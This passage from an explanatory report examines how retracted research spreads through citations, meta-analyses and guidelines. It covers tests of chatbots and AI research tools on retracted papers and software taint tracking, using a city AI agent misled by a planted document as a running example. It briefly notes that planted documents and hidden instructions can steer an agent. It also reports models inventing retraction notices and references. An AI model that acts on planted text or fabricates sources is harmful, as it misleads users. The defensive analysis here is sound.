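A 2026 preprint by Studd, Avenell and colleagues found that retractions and other journal notices had almost no effect on citations. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* reports that they followed 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher in Iran. Studd's co-authors had reported all 172 to the journals in 2019. The journals later retracted 23, published expressions of concern about 38, attached some other notice to 41 and left 70 without one. Citations to papers with and without notices rose and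 fell in much the same way, peaking 45 to 65 months after publication.

The notices came five years after publication on average, about when citations were peaking anyway, so a modest effect would be hard to see. The 70 papers without notices are also an imperfect comparison group, because if readers became wary of everything Asemi had written, citations to both groups would have fallen together. Studd and colleagues think their result applies more widely because the papers came from 65 journals. Schneider, asked for comment by The Scientist, was less convinced. The matched studies cover far more authors and are better evidence about a typical retraction, but the Asemi case suggests that a late or mild notice may have little effect.

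### How far a retracted result travels

An article can pick up a bad result from a second article without citing the paper that first reported it. Two case studies looked for this and had different findings.

van der Vet and Nijveen (2016), in *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, traced a 2012 paper from the journal Nature. It reported that blocking a protein called sirtuin-2 prevents one form of cell death. Nature retracted it in February 2014, after several groups could not reproduce the finding. Van der Vet and Nijveen collected every article that cited the paper, every article that cited those, and so on until the chains ran out. By March 2015 the network held 1,626 articles, only 57 of which cited the paper directly. Apart from the article that had prompted the retraction, just two of the 57 showed any awareness that the result was in doubt.

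They then searched the network for articles on sirtuins and cell death that did not cite the original paper. None of the ten they found repeated the retracted result. One contained a similar sentence, but it cited a source outside the network. A rule that spread distrust along every citation would have marked more than 1,500 articles linked to the paper only through other articles, including these ten, which were the most likely to repeat its result.

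Van der Vet and Nijveen suggest that this happened because the paper was so visible that anyone writing about the result knew where it came from and cited it directly. They speculate that results from obscure journals spread more slowly but lose the link to their source more easily. Their search covered only the first year after the retraction, and its keywords would miss an article that relied on the result without using them.

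Hsiao and Schneider summarize a study in which Schneider and colleagues followed a clinical trial report that a journal had retracted because of falsified data. Only five of 112 later citations mentioned the retraction. The team also examined 161 citations to 35 later articles that described the trial's methods or results. In 23 of those citations (14%), the citing authors relied on information from the falsified trial without citing it, so a cleanup limited to direct citations would have missed them.

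Two cases cannot establish how often indirect spread happens, but they show that the citation graph is a poor guide to it. Following every link marks far too much, and stopping after one link can miss real damage. Both teams had to read the articles to find out whether the damage had spread. In the Nature case, two later papers by unconnected researchers suggest that the retracted result may have been right, much as a battery might really last twelve years even if the test showing it was fabricated.

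### Doubt about sound papers

Retraction can also reduce citations to other papers that have nothing wrong with them. Azoulay and colleagues took 1,104 retracted biomedical papers and used PubMed's similarity measure to find other papers on the same subjects. The measure relies heavily on keywords assigned by professional indexers, so neither the authors nor the citations between papers determine what counts as related. They kept only papers that had appeared before the retraction and shared no author with the retracted paper, and compared each one with neighboring papers in the same journal issue.

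After the retraction, citations to the related papers fell by 5.7% relative to their neighbors, and the loss grew over the years. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the average affected field lost 75 citations in total. Fewer new papers also appeared in these fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more sharply.

The effect depended heavily on the reason for the retraction. Citations to related papers fell 6.2% when the retracted results were clearly invalid, but did not fall when the retraction cast no doubt on the results, as with duplicate publication. Nearly all of the drop followed deliberate deception, and honest mistakes in this group had no measurable effect on average.

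Papers that had built on the bad result explain little of this loss. In the group with clearly invalid results, only about 2% of the related papers had cited the retracted one. These lost more citations, nearly 15%, but there were too few of them to account for the average. Most of the loss therefore looks like overtainting. But related papers that the retracted paper had cited received 6.1% more citations afterward, perhaps because researchers went back to work they still trusted.

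Azoulay and colleagues consider a more favorable explanation, that researchers learned the field was less promising than it had seemed and sensibly moved on. To separate this from a fear of association, they compared citations by academics with citations by company scientists, who presumably care less about academic reputation and more about whether a finding works. Both groups cut their citations to the retracted papers by similar amounts. Academics also cited the related papers less, while company scientists' citations to them hardly fell. This indirect comparison suggests that reputation is at least part of the cause.

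A field can lose useful findings when it avoids all work related to a retracted paper. In 2005 Woo-Suk Hwang's team claimed in Science to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, and the journal retracted the paper within a year amid findings of fraud. Researchers then avoided the whole line of work. In late 2007 a Harvard team showed that some of the lesser claims had pointed to a useful method of producing stem cells.

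Doubt also spreads from a retracted paper to its author's earlier work. Lu and colleagues examined 45,039 unretracted earlier papers by people with exactly one retraction and found that they lost 6.9% of their citations on average. The losses reached papers up to four citation steps back from the retracted one within the author's own work. When the authors had reported the error themselves, their earlier papers showed no measurable loss.

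An earlier paper cannot derive from a later one, so marking it as suspect when the later one is retracted is overtainting by the definition used here. It may still be reasonable, because someone who fabricated one dataset may have fabricated others. About 60% of the retractions that Azoulay and colleagues studied most closely belonged to cases with several retracted papers. An honest mistake is much weaker evidence about the rest of a person's work. Readers seem to make this distinction, which fits the earlier advice to be more suspicious after a planted document than after a misplaced decimal point. Citation data can't show whether 6.9% is the right amount of extra caution, because nobody checked how many of the 45,039 papers were sound.

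### Recalculating without the retracted trials

Citation studies show which papers cite a retracted study, but not whether their conclusions depend on it. Researchers can test this directly in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate by a stated formula. Anyone with the data can re-derive the estimate by removing the retracted study and running the formula again.

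In the simplest version, each trial gets a weight according to its precision, and the combined result is the weighted average. Let *M* be that average, *y* the result of the retracted trial and *s* its share of the total weight. Removing the trial changes the average by

s/(1 − s) × (M − y).

Suppose a fabricated trial reports a benefit 10 points above the pooled average. If all trials are weighted equally, removing it lowers the average by 2.5 points in a pool of five and by about half a point in a pool of twenty. The effect of removing it depends on how much of the evidence it supplied and how far it differed from the rest.

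Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did such recalculations on a large scale in the VITALITY project, described in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They identified 1,330 retracted clinical trials and searched everything that cited them for systematic reviews that had included their data in a meta-analysis. They found 847 such reviews, containing 4,095 meta-analyses. They first repeated each original calculation and reproduced the published result for 3,902 of them. They then removed the retracted trials and recalculated with the same methods.

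| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Either direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

A change of direction means, for example, that a treatment that appeared to help now appears to harm. A change in significance means that the result crossed the conventional threshold for treating it as a finding rather than possible chance. The percentages take into account that many of the meta-analyses shared a trial or came from the same review.

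About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance without the retracted trials. Small ones were more fragile, as the formula would suggest. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with twenty or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), probably because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them. Of the 4,095 meta-analyses, 5% had no trials left once the retracted ones were removed.

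The stated reason for a retraction did little to predict whether a meta-analysis would change direction. The direction of the result changed in 8.5% of meta-analyses where the retraction involved data problems and in 8.0% of the others. Someone who rechecked only the reviews affected by suspected fraud would have missed many changed results.

A result that changes when a retracted trial is removed may still have been true. Removing any trial, good or bad, leaves less data, and that alone can make a result lose statistical significance. To separate this effect from the effect of bad data, researchers would have to remove comparable sound trials and see how often results changed. The VITALITY figures show how often the remaining evidence no longer supported the published result, and anyone deciding whether to keep a result needs to know that.

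A smaller study, *Inclusion of Retracted Studies in Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Interventions* (Graña Possamai, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025), recalculated 166 meta-analyses without the retracted studies. They came from 50 reviews in leading general medical journals. According to a summary by CRESS, the researchers' institute, 96% of the new estimates fell within the original margins of uncertainty, and 11% of the results changed in statistical significance. Yet 19% of the estimates changed in size by at least half. Both can be true if many of the original margins were wide. In 14% of the reviews, the change would have altered the clinical meaning of the abstract's results.

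Bakker and colleagues describe an earlier study of 229 meta-analyses, which also found that removing the retracted data made little difference to most of them. They describe exceptions too. One meta-analysis had found that ivermectin reduced deaths from Covid-19, but that finding disappeared without two flawed studies. In another case, researchers removed one trial with fabricated data from 22 meta-analyses of apixaban, a blood thinner, and more than half of the analyses changed. Of the estimates affected, 87% no longer favored the drug and another 5% favored the alternative.

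An average survival rate is therefore little help in judging a single source. Removing a minor trial may change nothing, while removing one that supplies most of the evidence can overturn a whole set of reviews. Discarding every meta-analysis in the VITALITY sample would have lost roughly four results that held up for each one that changed, but keeping them all would have left hundreds of changed results in use. Under the cost rule, a 20.6% chance of being bad justifies keeping an unchecked result only if the harm from a bad one is less than about four times the value of a good one. Medical results will often fail that test, and recalculating takes little work when the data are at hand.

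Xu and colleagues could not reproduce 193 of the meta-analyses exactly, often because the reviews reported their inputs incompletely or inconsistently. They had already excluded other reviews that did not report individual trial results. Nobody can tell from the published record whether the conclusions of these reviews would hold without the retracted papers.

### From reviews to medical guidelines

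Xu and colleagues also checked which guidelines for doctors had drawn on the most seriously affected reviews. They found 218 meta-analyses, in 68 reviews, where the direction reversed and the result either crossed the line of significance or was still significant afterward. In total, 157 guideline documents had drawn on those reviews.

The figure of 157 is easy to misread. In *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials on the Evidence Ecosystem*, a letter to the BMJ, which published VITALITY, He, Zhai and Zhang (2025) argue that including a retracted trial seldom distorts a review, and that a guideline can cite a distorted review without being distorted itself. Guideline writers also weigh other evidence, the certainty of each finding and what patients value. He and colleagues add that a changed result about deaths should count for more than one about a laboratory measurement.

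VITALITY's examples support the second objection. A 2006 review compared two drugs against nausea after surgery. One drug carried a 36% higher risk of nausea than the other, but removing the retracted trials left only three of the 19, and the difference disappeared. A 2014 guideline cited the review but never used that result. It did cite the review's evidence on side effects when it stated that the safety of anti-nausea drugs was well established. All eight trials behind one of those results, on dizziness, were retracted. Counting citations would treat the nausea and dizziness results alike, though only the dizziness result contributed to the guideline's advice.

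Xu and colleagues also state that one retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 trials that entered any of the meta-analyses. Three quarters of the retracted trials entered none, and the average across all 1,330 is about 0.6 reviews per trial. However, the study may have undercounted the affected guidelines, which it put at 157, because its search covered only documents in English and missed any that had used a retracted trial directly.

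### Reviews that nobody corrects

More careful searching would have prevented some of this. In VITALITY, 38% of the reviews appeared after a trial they included had been retracted, and their authors could have checked. The other 62% appeared before any of their trials had been retracted, so the only remedy is to correct them after the retraction.

Systematic reviews that cite retracted trials are rarely corrected, even when someone points out the problem. Bakker and colleagues report a study in which researchers alerted review authors who had cited retracted clinical trials. A year later, 89% of the reviews remained uncorrected. Many may not have needed new conclusions, since removing one trial leaves the conclusions of most meta-analyses unchanged. But readers cannot tell whether an uncorrected review was rechecked and found sound or was never rechecked. Bakker and colleagues therefore recommend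 that authors publish a statement after every such retraction, even if it reports only that a reanalysis changed nothing.

The city would therefore need to make somebody responsible for rechecking each output and recording the result, because a notice about document 7 would not be enough.

### Why AI outputs may behave differently

There are several reasons to doubt that four in five AI summaries would hold up without their retracted sources, even if four in five medical meta-analyses do.

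A meta-analysis averages its sources, which limits the influence of any one of them. An AI agent may base a claim entirely on a single document, as agents often did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Few of the retracted trials had that much influence. An AI report also contains many separate claims, and a bad source may affect none, one or all of them, so a survival rate for whole reports would not mean the same thing as one for single estimates.

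People who fabricate trials usually want a publication, and they can't know which reviews will later include it. But someone who plants a document for an AI agent can write it for a particular question and make it stand out. Hidden instructions have no counterpart in a meta-analysis, because text in the data can't change the formula.

Recalculation is also more reliable for a formula than for a language model. Xu and colleagues reproduced 95% of the original results before they removed any trials, so they could attribute later changes to the removal. An agent's reports vary from run to run, so the city would need to rerun the agent several times with document 7 included and compare those reports with the ones produced without it.

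Some differences favor AI systems. Rerunning an agent can take minutes, whereas Xu and colleagues needed 60 trained volunteers to extract the data for their recalculations. A system that logs its sources could also alert the owner of every affected output at once, without waiting for authors to notice a retraction. Experience with medical reviews suggests that alerting people is easier than getting them to make corrections.

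## Tests of chatbots and research tools on retracted work

Many people now ask chatbots to find and summarize papers. A retraction can protect these readers only if news of it reaches the AI tool, for example in training or through a check of the paper's status when someone asks a question.

A model can't learn from training about a retraction issued after its training data ended, and it may not connect an earlier retraction to the right paper. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess basic facts about them without searching the web. It named the right journal for 32.6% of a highly cited group and 2.7% of an uncited group. If a model can't link an abstract to its journal, it probably can't link it to a retraction notice in that journal either.

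Lookup fails when a tool finds a retracted paper but not its retraction notice. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) gives several reasons: publishers mark retractions in different ways, unmarked copies of papers are on other websites, and most academic search engines don't check live retraction data. Retraction Watch keeps a large database of retractions, but its cofounder Ivan Oransky avoids calling it comprehensive because people have to compile it by hand.

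### What models know without searching

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 test of ChatGPT 4o-mini. The model received the titles and abstracts of 217 widely publicized papers and rated the quality of each paper 30 times. Journals had retracted most of the papers, and the rest had corrections or other concerns. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received relatively high scores.

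The prompt didn't ask about retractions, so the model may have had the information and left it out. Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist quoted in Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted*, blamed journals and universities for marking retractions so poorly that people struggle to find them too. Poor marking is a weaker excuse in this test because the researchers chose papers that had received a lot of media attention.

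Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. The model answered positively about two-thirds of the time. Some of the claims may be true, but other researchers had shown at least one to be false more than a decade earlier.

In an April 2026 follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models directly about the 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Working offline from titles and abstracts, GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. For 125 of the papers, none of the models identified the retraction. When the models answered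 "no", their stated reason was often that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, so they may have searched the supplied text instead of drawing on their training.

False claims of retraction were rare. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 other articles, using their full text, and found 55 such claims among about 49,000 usable answers (0.11%). Nearly half of the responses contained no usable answer, so the true rate is less certain than this figure suggests. Some of the false claims included detailed invented notices. One notice alleged plagiarism and mathematical errors in an article and cited a journal that had not published it.

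Even this low rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 10 papers in a collection of 10,000 were retracted, a tool with the best model's rates would find about two of them and wrongly flag about 11 others. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a tool that flagged nothing would be correct for 99.9% of the papers. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that evaluations of AI research systems should score retraction awareness explicitly.

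Relying on a model to judge the papers would be far worse. When Thelwall asked whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 flagged nearly all of them, so withdrawing papers on that basis would remove almost the whole literature.

### The Boldt test

Joachim Boldt, a German researcher, has the most retractions of any author in Retraction Watch's ranking. Konradin Metze, of the State University of Campinas in Brazil, and his colleagues used Boldt's record to test 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. They gave each chatbot a list of 132 papers and asked which ones were retracted. The team published the average results in October 2025, and Retraction Watch reports them in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

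| Papers on the list | Number | Share the chatbots called retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Boldt's most cited retracted papers | 50 | Fewer than half |
| Boldt's most cited unretracted papers | 50 | Almost 18% |
| Papers by other authors named J. Boldt | 32 | About 4.5% |

The chatbots labeled sources rather than derived outputs, but the consequences of their errors resemble those of both undertainting and overtainting. An average chatbot would leave more than 25 retracted papers in use and discard about nine unretracted papers by Boldt and one or two by other authors. At least 29% of its flags would be wrong.

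The chatbots flagged Boldt's own unretracted papers about four times as often as unretracted papers by other J. Boldts, which suggests that they weren't reacting only to the name. They may have treated his retractions as evidence against everything he wrote. They may also have confused papers with similar titles, since an author's retracted and unretracted work often covers the same subjects. Adding papers on those subjects by unconnected authors would help to separate the two explanations.

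Some suspicion of Boldt's remaining papers is reasonable, just as it is reasonable for people to cite an author's earlier work less after a retraction. But Metze's team asked whether journals had retracted the papers, which is a matter of record. If a chatbot reports a suspicion as a retraction, the user may discard a paper that only needed a closer look.

Three months later the team queried seven of the chatbots again, with both the original prompt and a shorter one. Some of the chatbots' answers were now hedged, for example calling a paper "worth double-checking". Metze considers such answers useless in practice. They prompt a check instead of a withdrawal, but looking up a paper's status takes little effort, so a user might as well look up all 132 papers.

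### Tools that search

One comparison suggests that good retraction data helps research tools avoid citing retracted papers. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then began using retraction data from several sources, including publishers and Retraction Watch. In an August test of the same papers, it still cited five. Other changes to the product may have contributed to the drop.

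In 2026, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Between June and September 2025, they tested nine free tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

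| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in overview or article list without warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity (July 2025) | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus (July 2025) | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS (July 2025) | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are made for research, yet none of them handled any paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on databases that miss recent retractions. Asking a question a second time also changed the rating for about 3% of ChatGPT 4's answers and 25% of those from Consensus.

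The last column is hard to interpret, because a tool could avoid an error by failing to find the paper. The researchers also never asked the tools whether a sound paper was retracted, so the study doesn't measure how often the tools would wrongly say yes.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. They counted separately how often each chatbot relied on a retracted paper and how often it gave a warning. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and gave a warning in about 46. Grok 3 based 69 on them and gave a warning in 32. DeepSeek-v3 based only one answer on a retracted paper, which would make it look the safest of the three by that count alone, but it invented references in 82 of its answers.

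None of the three labeled any of 20 unretracted papers as retracted. Twenty papers are too few to rule out a meaningful false-alarm rate, since a model that wrongly flags 5% of papers would flag none of 20 more than a third of the time. All of these tests of retracted papers used models released in 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

### Whether a model drops a withdrawn premise

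Even if a tool finds the retraction notice, the model still has to stop relying on the retracted result. Suppose the city's agent has learned that the battery test was fabricated, and an employee asks, "Since the battery lasts twelve years, when should we budget for replacements?" A good answer would challenge the premise before discussing budgets.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a user's circumstances change. In some, new information directly replaces an old fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In others, the change affects an old fact indirectly, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers asked each model whether the old fact still held, and separately gave it a request that assumed it did.

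| Model | Direct change: asked about the old fact | Direct change: request assumes it | Indirect change: asked about the old fact | Indirect change: request assumes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 69% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 42% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 9% | 2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified an outdated fact when asked about it, but it often followed requests that assumed the fact was still true. When LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, had retrieved the updated fact, 99% of its responses to such requests still failed.

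Users in *STALE* never say that an old fact is wrong, so models might do better with an explicit withdrawal notice. The benchmark also can't detect excessive doubt, because every scenario contains a real change. A model that rejected every premise would do well on the loaded requests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, measured both excessive and insufficient doubt in 100 constructed cases, each with a memory that resembled the outdated one but remained valid. Their system's premise checker made no mistakes, but they had supplied the dependencies between memories, which a real system would have to work out.

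A claim can also keep influencing a model after an explicit correction. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave nine open models short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The models then had to predict the day in a sentence confirming the meeting. Comparison texts assigned Thursday to a dinner instead, so the models saw the same word without a withdrawn claim about the meeting. In eight of the nine models, the odds of the old day relative to the new one were roughly two to ten times as high after a correction as in the comparison texts. These odds are relative, so they don't show that the models usually answered "Thursday".

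This happens because a model computes an internal representation of each word as it reads it, and a later correction does not change the earlier representations. The model can still draw on them when it processes later text, directly or through the words in between. Ding concludes that adding a correction works less well than removing the text it corrects. For the city, this is a reason to rerun the agent without document 7 rather than add a note that the document is false.

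But starting afresh can also discard good information. *Knowledge After Collapse*, a paper from November 2026, describes a test of two small models, Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. After a model changed its answer, the researchers asked the question again without the earlier conversation. Persistent false answers fell from 2 in 200 to none. In a separate set of cases where the conversation had correctly changed the model's answer, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh start removed the correction too.

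Deleting an error from one source may not keep it out of later outputs. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted false details from earlier AI-written articles. GLM and DeepSeek models then wrote new articles from the edited versions and a packet of other accounts. The packet still contained the errors, and they reappeared in the new articles. The effect of the edits varied between cases, so the earlier articles had some influence. Deleting the battery's lifetime from summary A would have a similarly limited effect if the agent could still read document 7.

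Chatbots can answer more accurately when given an external record of which claims still hold. In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a program to track which claims a conversation had revised and which other claims depended on them. Their tests included long lists of facts in which later entries replaced 35% to 40% of the earlier ones. On questions that needed only one current fact, accuracy was 46% to 95% without the record, depending on the model, and 94% to 98% with it. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o, and the researchers supplied the updates in structured form for this result.

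The program treats every premise listed for a claim as necessary. The charging claim would therefore remain after the loss of document 7 only if the city had recorded documents 3 and 7 separately, as in a support label.

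## Taint tracking in ordinary software: precision and cost

A citation shows that one paper mentions another, but someone has to read both to find out whether the citing paper relied on the cited one. In software, taint-tracking tools can record reliance as a program runs, one instruction at a time. Security researchers have built such tools for more than twenty years, mainly to catch attacks, and have measured how often they mark too much or too little data as tainted.

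### Following a mark through five lines

Dynamic taint analysis tracks data while a program runs. It needs three kinds of rule, which Schwartz and colleagues together call a taint policy: which inputs to mark, how marks pass from one value to the next, and where to check for them. This five-line program, adapted from one of their examples, uses all three:

1. x = a number received from the network
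2. y = 2 × x
3. z = 5
4. w = y + z
5. continue from the instruction at address w

If the number received is 20, the tracker does the following:

| Line | Result | Tainted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 20 | Yes | It came from the network |
| 2 | y = 40 | Yes | x is tainted |
| 3 | z = 5 | No | The programmer wrote this number |
| 4 | w = 45 | Yes | y is tainted |
| 5 | The tracker stops the program | | The address is tainted |

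Line 5 is the sensitive operation. Many attacks overwrite the address where a program will continue, so that it runs the attacker's code. There is rarely a good reason to let an outsider choose that address, so a tainted address is strong evidence of an attack.

*Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) introduced TaintCheck, which applies these rules to compiled programs without needing their source code. For each tainted byte of memory, TaintCheck can keep a pointer to a record of the input that the byte came from, and it can chain these records together so that an investigator can trace an alarm back to the original message. The city would need marks of this kind, because with only a yes or no it could not tell whether a note's taint came from document 7 or from some other web page.

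TaintCheck detected all six attacks in the main test, three of which were real exploits against server software. Newsome and Song also ran 15 ordinary programs under it and got no false alarms with its default settings. One of these programs, a server that looks up internet addresses, handled 158,855 recorded queries from Princeton University. When they also marked data read from files as untrusted, two programs set off false alarms because each used part of its own configuration file to calculate a memory address.

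These results concern alarms, though, and a tracker can wrongly mark thousands of values without raising an alarm if none of them reaches a sensitive operation. Someone deciding which outputs to withdraw has to deal with every marked output, so the accuracy of the marks matters much more to them.

### Where marks disappear and where they pile up

A taint mark can disappear when a program uses tainted data to look something up. Microsoft's IIS web server converted incoming letters to another character format by looking each one up in a table. The converted letters were copies of values the programmers had put in the table, so TaintCheck's rules would leave them unmarked, even though the sender had chosen every one.

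One remedy is to mark a value whenever the program used tainted data to locate it. Schwartz and colleagues show how this overtaints, using the example of the network tool tcpdump, which reads the first byte of each packet to pick the right printing routine from a table. This is normal behavior, but the rule would set off an alarm on every substantial run of tcpdump.

Security researchers disagreed about the value of this remedy, called pointer tainting. Asia Slowinska and Herbert Bos argued that it had serious built-in problems with false alarms and missed attacks. *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replied that many of their objections apply only to analyzing malware, such as detecting a program that secretly records keystrokes, and not to protecting a program's memory from corruption. The distinction is plausible because memory protection needs correct marks at only a few sensitive operations,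 whereas following keystrokes through a whole computer needs them nearly everywhere.

Data can also lose its mark when it is stored. Newsome and Song mention a news server that wrote network data to disk and later read it back. A tracker that treats all files on disk as clean would miss the taint when the server read the data back. An AI agent could lose the mark in the same way if it saves a note on document 7 and opens the note in a later session.

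Marks build up because the basic rules only add them. Schwartz and colleagues call this taint spread: the longer the program runs, the more values carry a mark and the less each mark means. A tracker can safely remove some of them. Programs often set a value to zero by combining it with itself in an operation that always gives zero, and TaintCheck recognizes the common forms of this and clears the mark. It can also clear a mark after the program has checked the data, for example to confirm that a number is within the allowed range. That is safe only if the check covers the relevant danger. Checking that a battery's lifetime is a plausible number of years would not show that anyone had measured it.

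### When tainted data only decides which line runs

Tainted data can affect a result without supplying any part of it:

1. x = a number received from the network
2. if x is 1, do line 3; otherwise skip to line 4
3. y = 1
4. z = 42

Line 3 gives y a number that the programmer wrote, so the rules so far leave y unmarked, but whoever sends x decides whether y becomes 1. The value of z doesn't depend on x, because line 4 runs either way.

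Ignoring this kind of influence leads to undertainting. Newsome and Song point out that a program could copy x exactly into y, without passing on a mark, by testing x against every possible value in turn and setting y to match. They still left branches out of TaintCheck, because outside data routinely affects which branch ordinary programs take, and there was no reliable way to tell an attack from normal use. The battery-fire warning missing from note 11 shows the same problem in an AI agent.

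Watching a single run is not enough to trace such influence. If x is 2, line 3 never runs and the tracker records no change to y, even though y kept its old value because of x. Schwartz and colleagues explain that an analyst has to consider the path the program did not take to find out what depends on a branch. They suggest combining the tracker with static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

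The standard rule for including branches is to mark everything the program writes between the branch and the point where the alternative paths meet again. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) shows how this rule can add too many marks, using a short routine that turns plus signs into spaces, so "Hello+World" becomes "Hello World". Each output character should carry only the mark of the matching input character. But the routine also stops with an error if it finds a space in the input, so the alternative paths don't meet again until the routine ends. Once the program reaches the plus sign, every later character gets the plus sign's mark as well as its own.

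The same thing happened in larger tools. Hough and Bell describe a tool for diagnosing configuration errors. It identified almost every setting as a possible cause when its developers included all branches. Another tool, meant to find the inputs that had caused a program to fail, marked nearly all of one program's inputs, of which there were about 15 million.

### Measuring both errors

Researchers have tried a middle course, following only some branches. *DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out which values lead down each path. According to Hough and Bell, DTA++ passes marks only along paths that a single input value can reach. If only x = 1 leads to line 3, knowing that line 3 ran reveals the exact value of x, whereas it reveals very little if half of all possible numbers lead there.

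A simpler rule follows only branches that test whether two values are equal. Hough and Bell's own method, Conflux, starts from that rule and limits how far each branch's influence extends. It also has a special rule for loops, where many conditions can trigger the same assignment and the link to any one of them is weak.

They compared four rules on 48 tests built from widely used Java code. Each test converted text from one format to another, such as turning "<" into the code that web pages use for it. These conversions preserve all the information, so the correct marks are known: each output character should carry the mark of the input it represents. Every input had eight symbols, each with its own mark. Adding up their results for all 48 tests gives these totals:

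| Which branches the tracker follows | Real links missed (of 1,404) | False marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 650 (46%) | 0 |
| All | 0 | 9,436 |
| Equality tests only | 132 (9%) | 2,339 |
| Conflux | 240 (17%) | 96 |

The two zeros result from the choice of test cases, because Hough and Bell chose only conversions on which ignoring branches would produce no false marks and following all of them would miss nothing. Only the other figures are findings. Ignoring branches missed almost half of the real links, and following all of them produced nearly seven false marks for every correct one.

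That ratio depends partly on the length of the input. In many tests, following every branch linked every input symbol to every output symbol, so only one mark in eight was right with eight symbols, and only one in 1,024 would be right with 1,024. When Hough and Bell lengthened the inputs to 1,024 symbols, the accuracy score for following every branch fell toward zero in 45 of the 48 tests. Conflux's score fell in only two, and the score for ignoring branches didn't change in any.

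Of the two selective rules, the equality rule found 108 real links that Conflux missed, but it also produced 2,351 more marks in total. If someone had to check every marked link, the extra checks would be worthwhile only if missing a real link were worse than doing about 22 checks. That is easily true for a drug dose, but it may not be for a note on bus charging times. These proportions apply to text conversion in Java and could be quite different for other programs.

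Hough and Bell set the correct answers by reasoning about each conversion, because changing a single input symbol, running the program again and comparing the outputs can mislead. In their example, changing one character in a web request made the text on the resulting page longer, so all the later characters moved. A position-by-position comparison would count all of those characters as affected by the change. Someone comparing two versions of an AI-written report would have to allow for the same effect.

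They also observe that no definition of overtainting suits every purpose. Suppose a program uses a tainted number to choose an item from a list in which all the items are identical. The program used the number, but the number made no difference to the result. An investigator reconstructing what the program did may want the link between the number and the result recorded, but someone deciding which results to discard does not.

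### The price in speed

Tracking every instruction is slow. Compressing a 15-megabyte package of source code took 8.2 seconds normally and 305 seconds under TaintCheck, about 37 times as long. Part of the slowdown came from the emulator TaintCheck runs in, which tripled the time even without tracking. Newsome and Song chose the compression test as a worst case because it keeps the processor busy throughout. A web server took about 25 milliseconds instead of one to deliver a small page, and the relative delay shrank for larger pages because the server spends more of its time waiting for the network.

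Later designs reduced the slowdown. Bosman, Slowinska and Bos, in *Minemu*, built a new emulator specifically for taint tracking and measured slowdowns of 1.5 to 3 times on real applications. But Tian, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *podft*, still describe slowdowns of more than ten times on large programs as an obstacle to using the technique.

An alarm can also come too late. Schwartz and colleagues note that a tracker like TaintCheck raises an alarm only when the program tries to use an overwritten address, not when the attacker overwrites it. In the meantime, the program may have changed files or sent messages, and stopping it does not undo these effects.

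### Tracing the effects of a break-in

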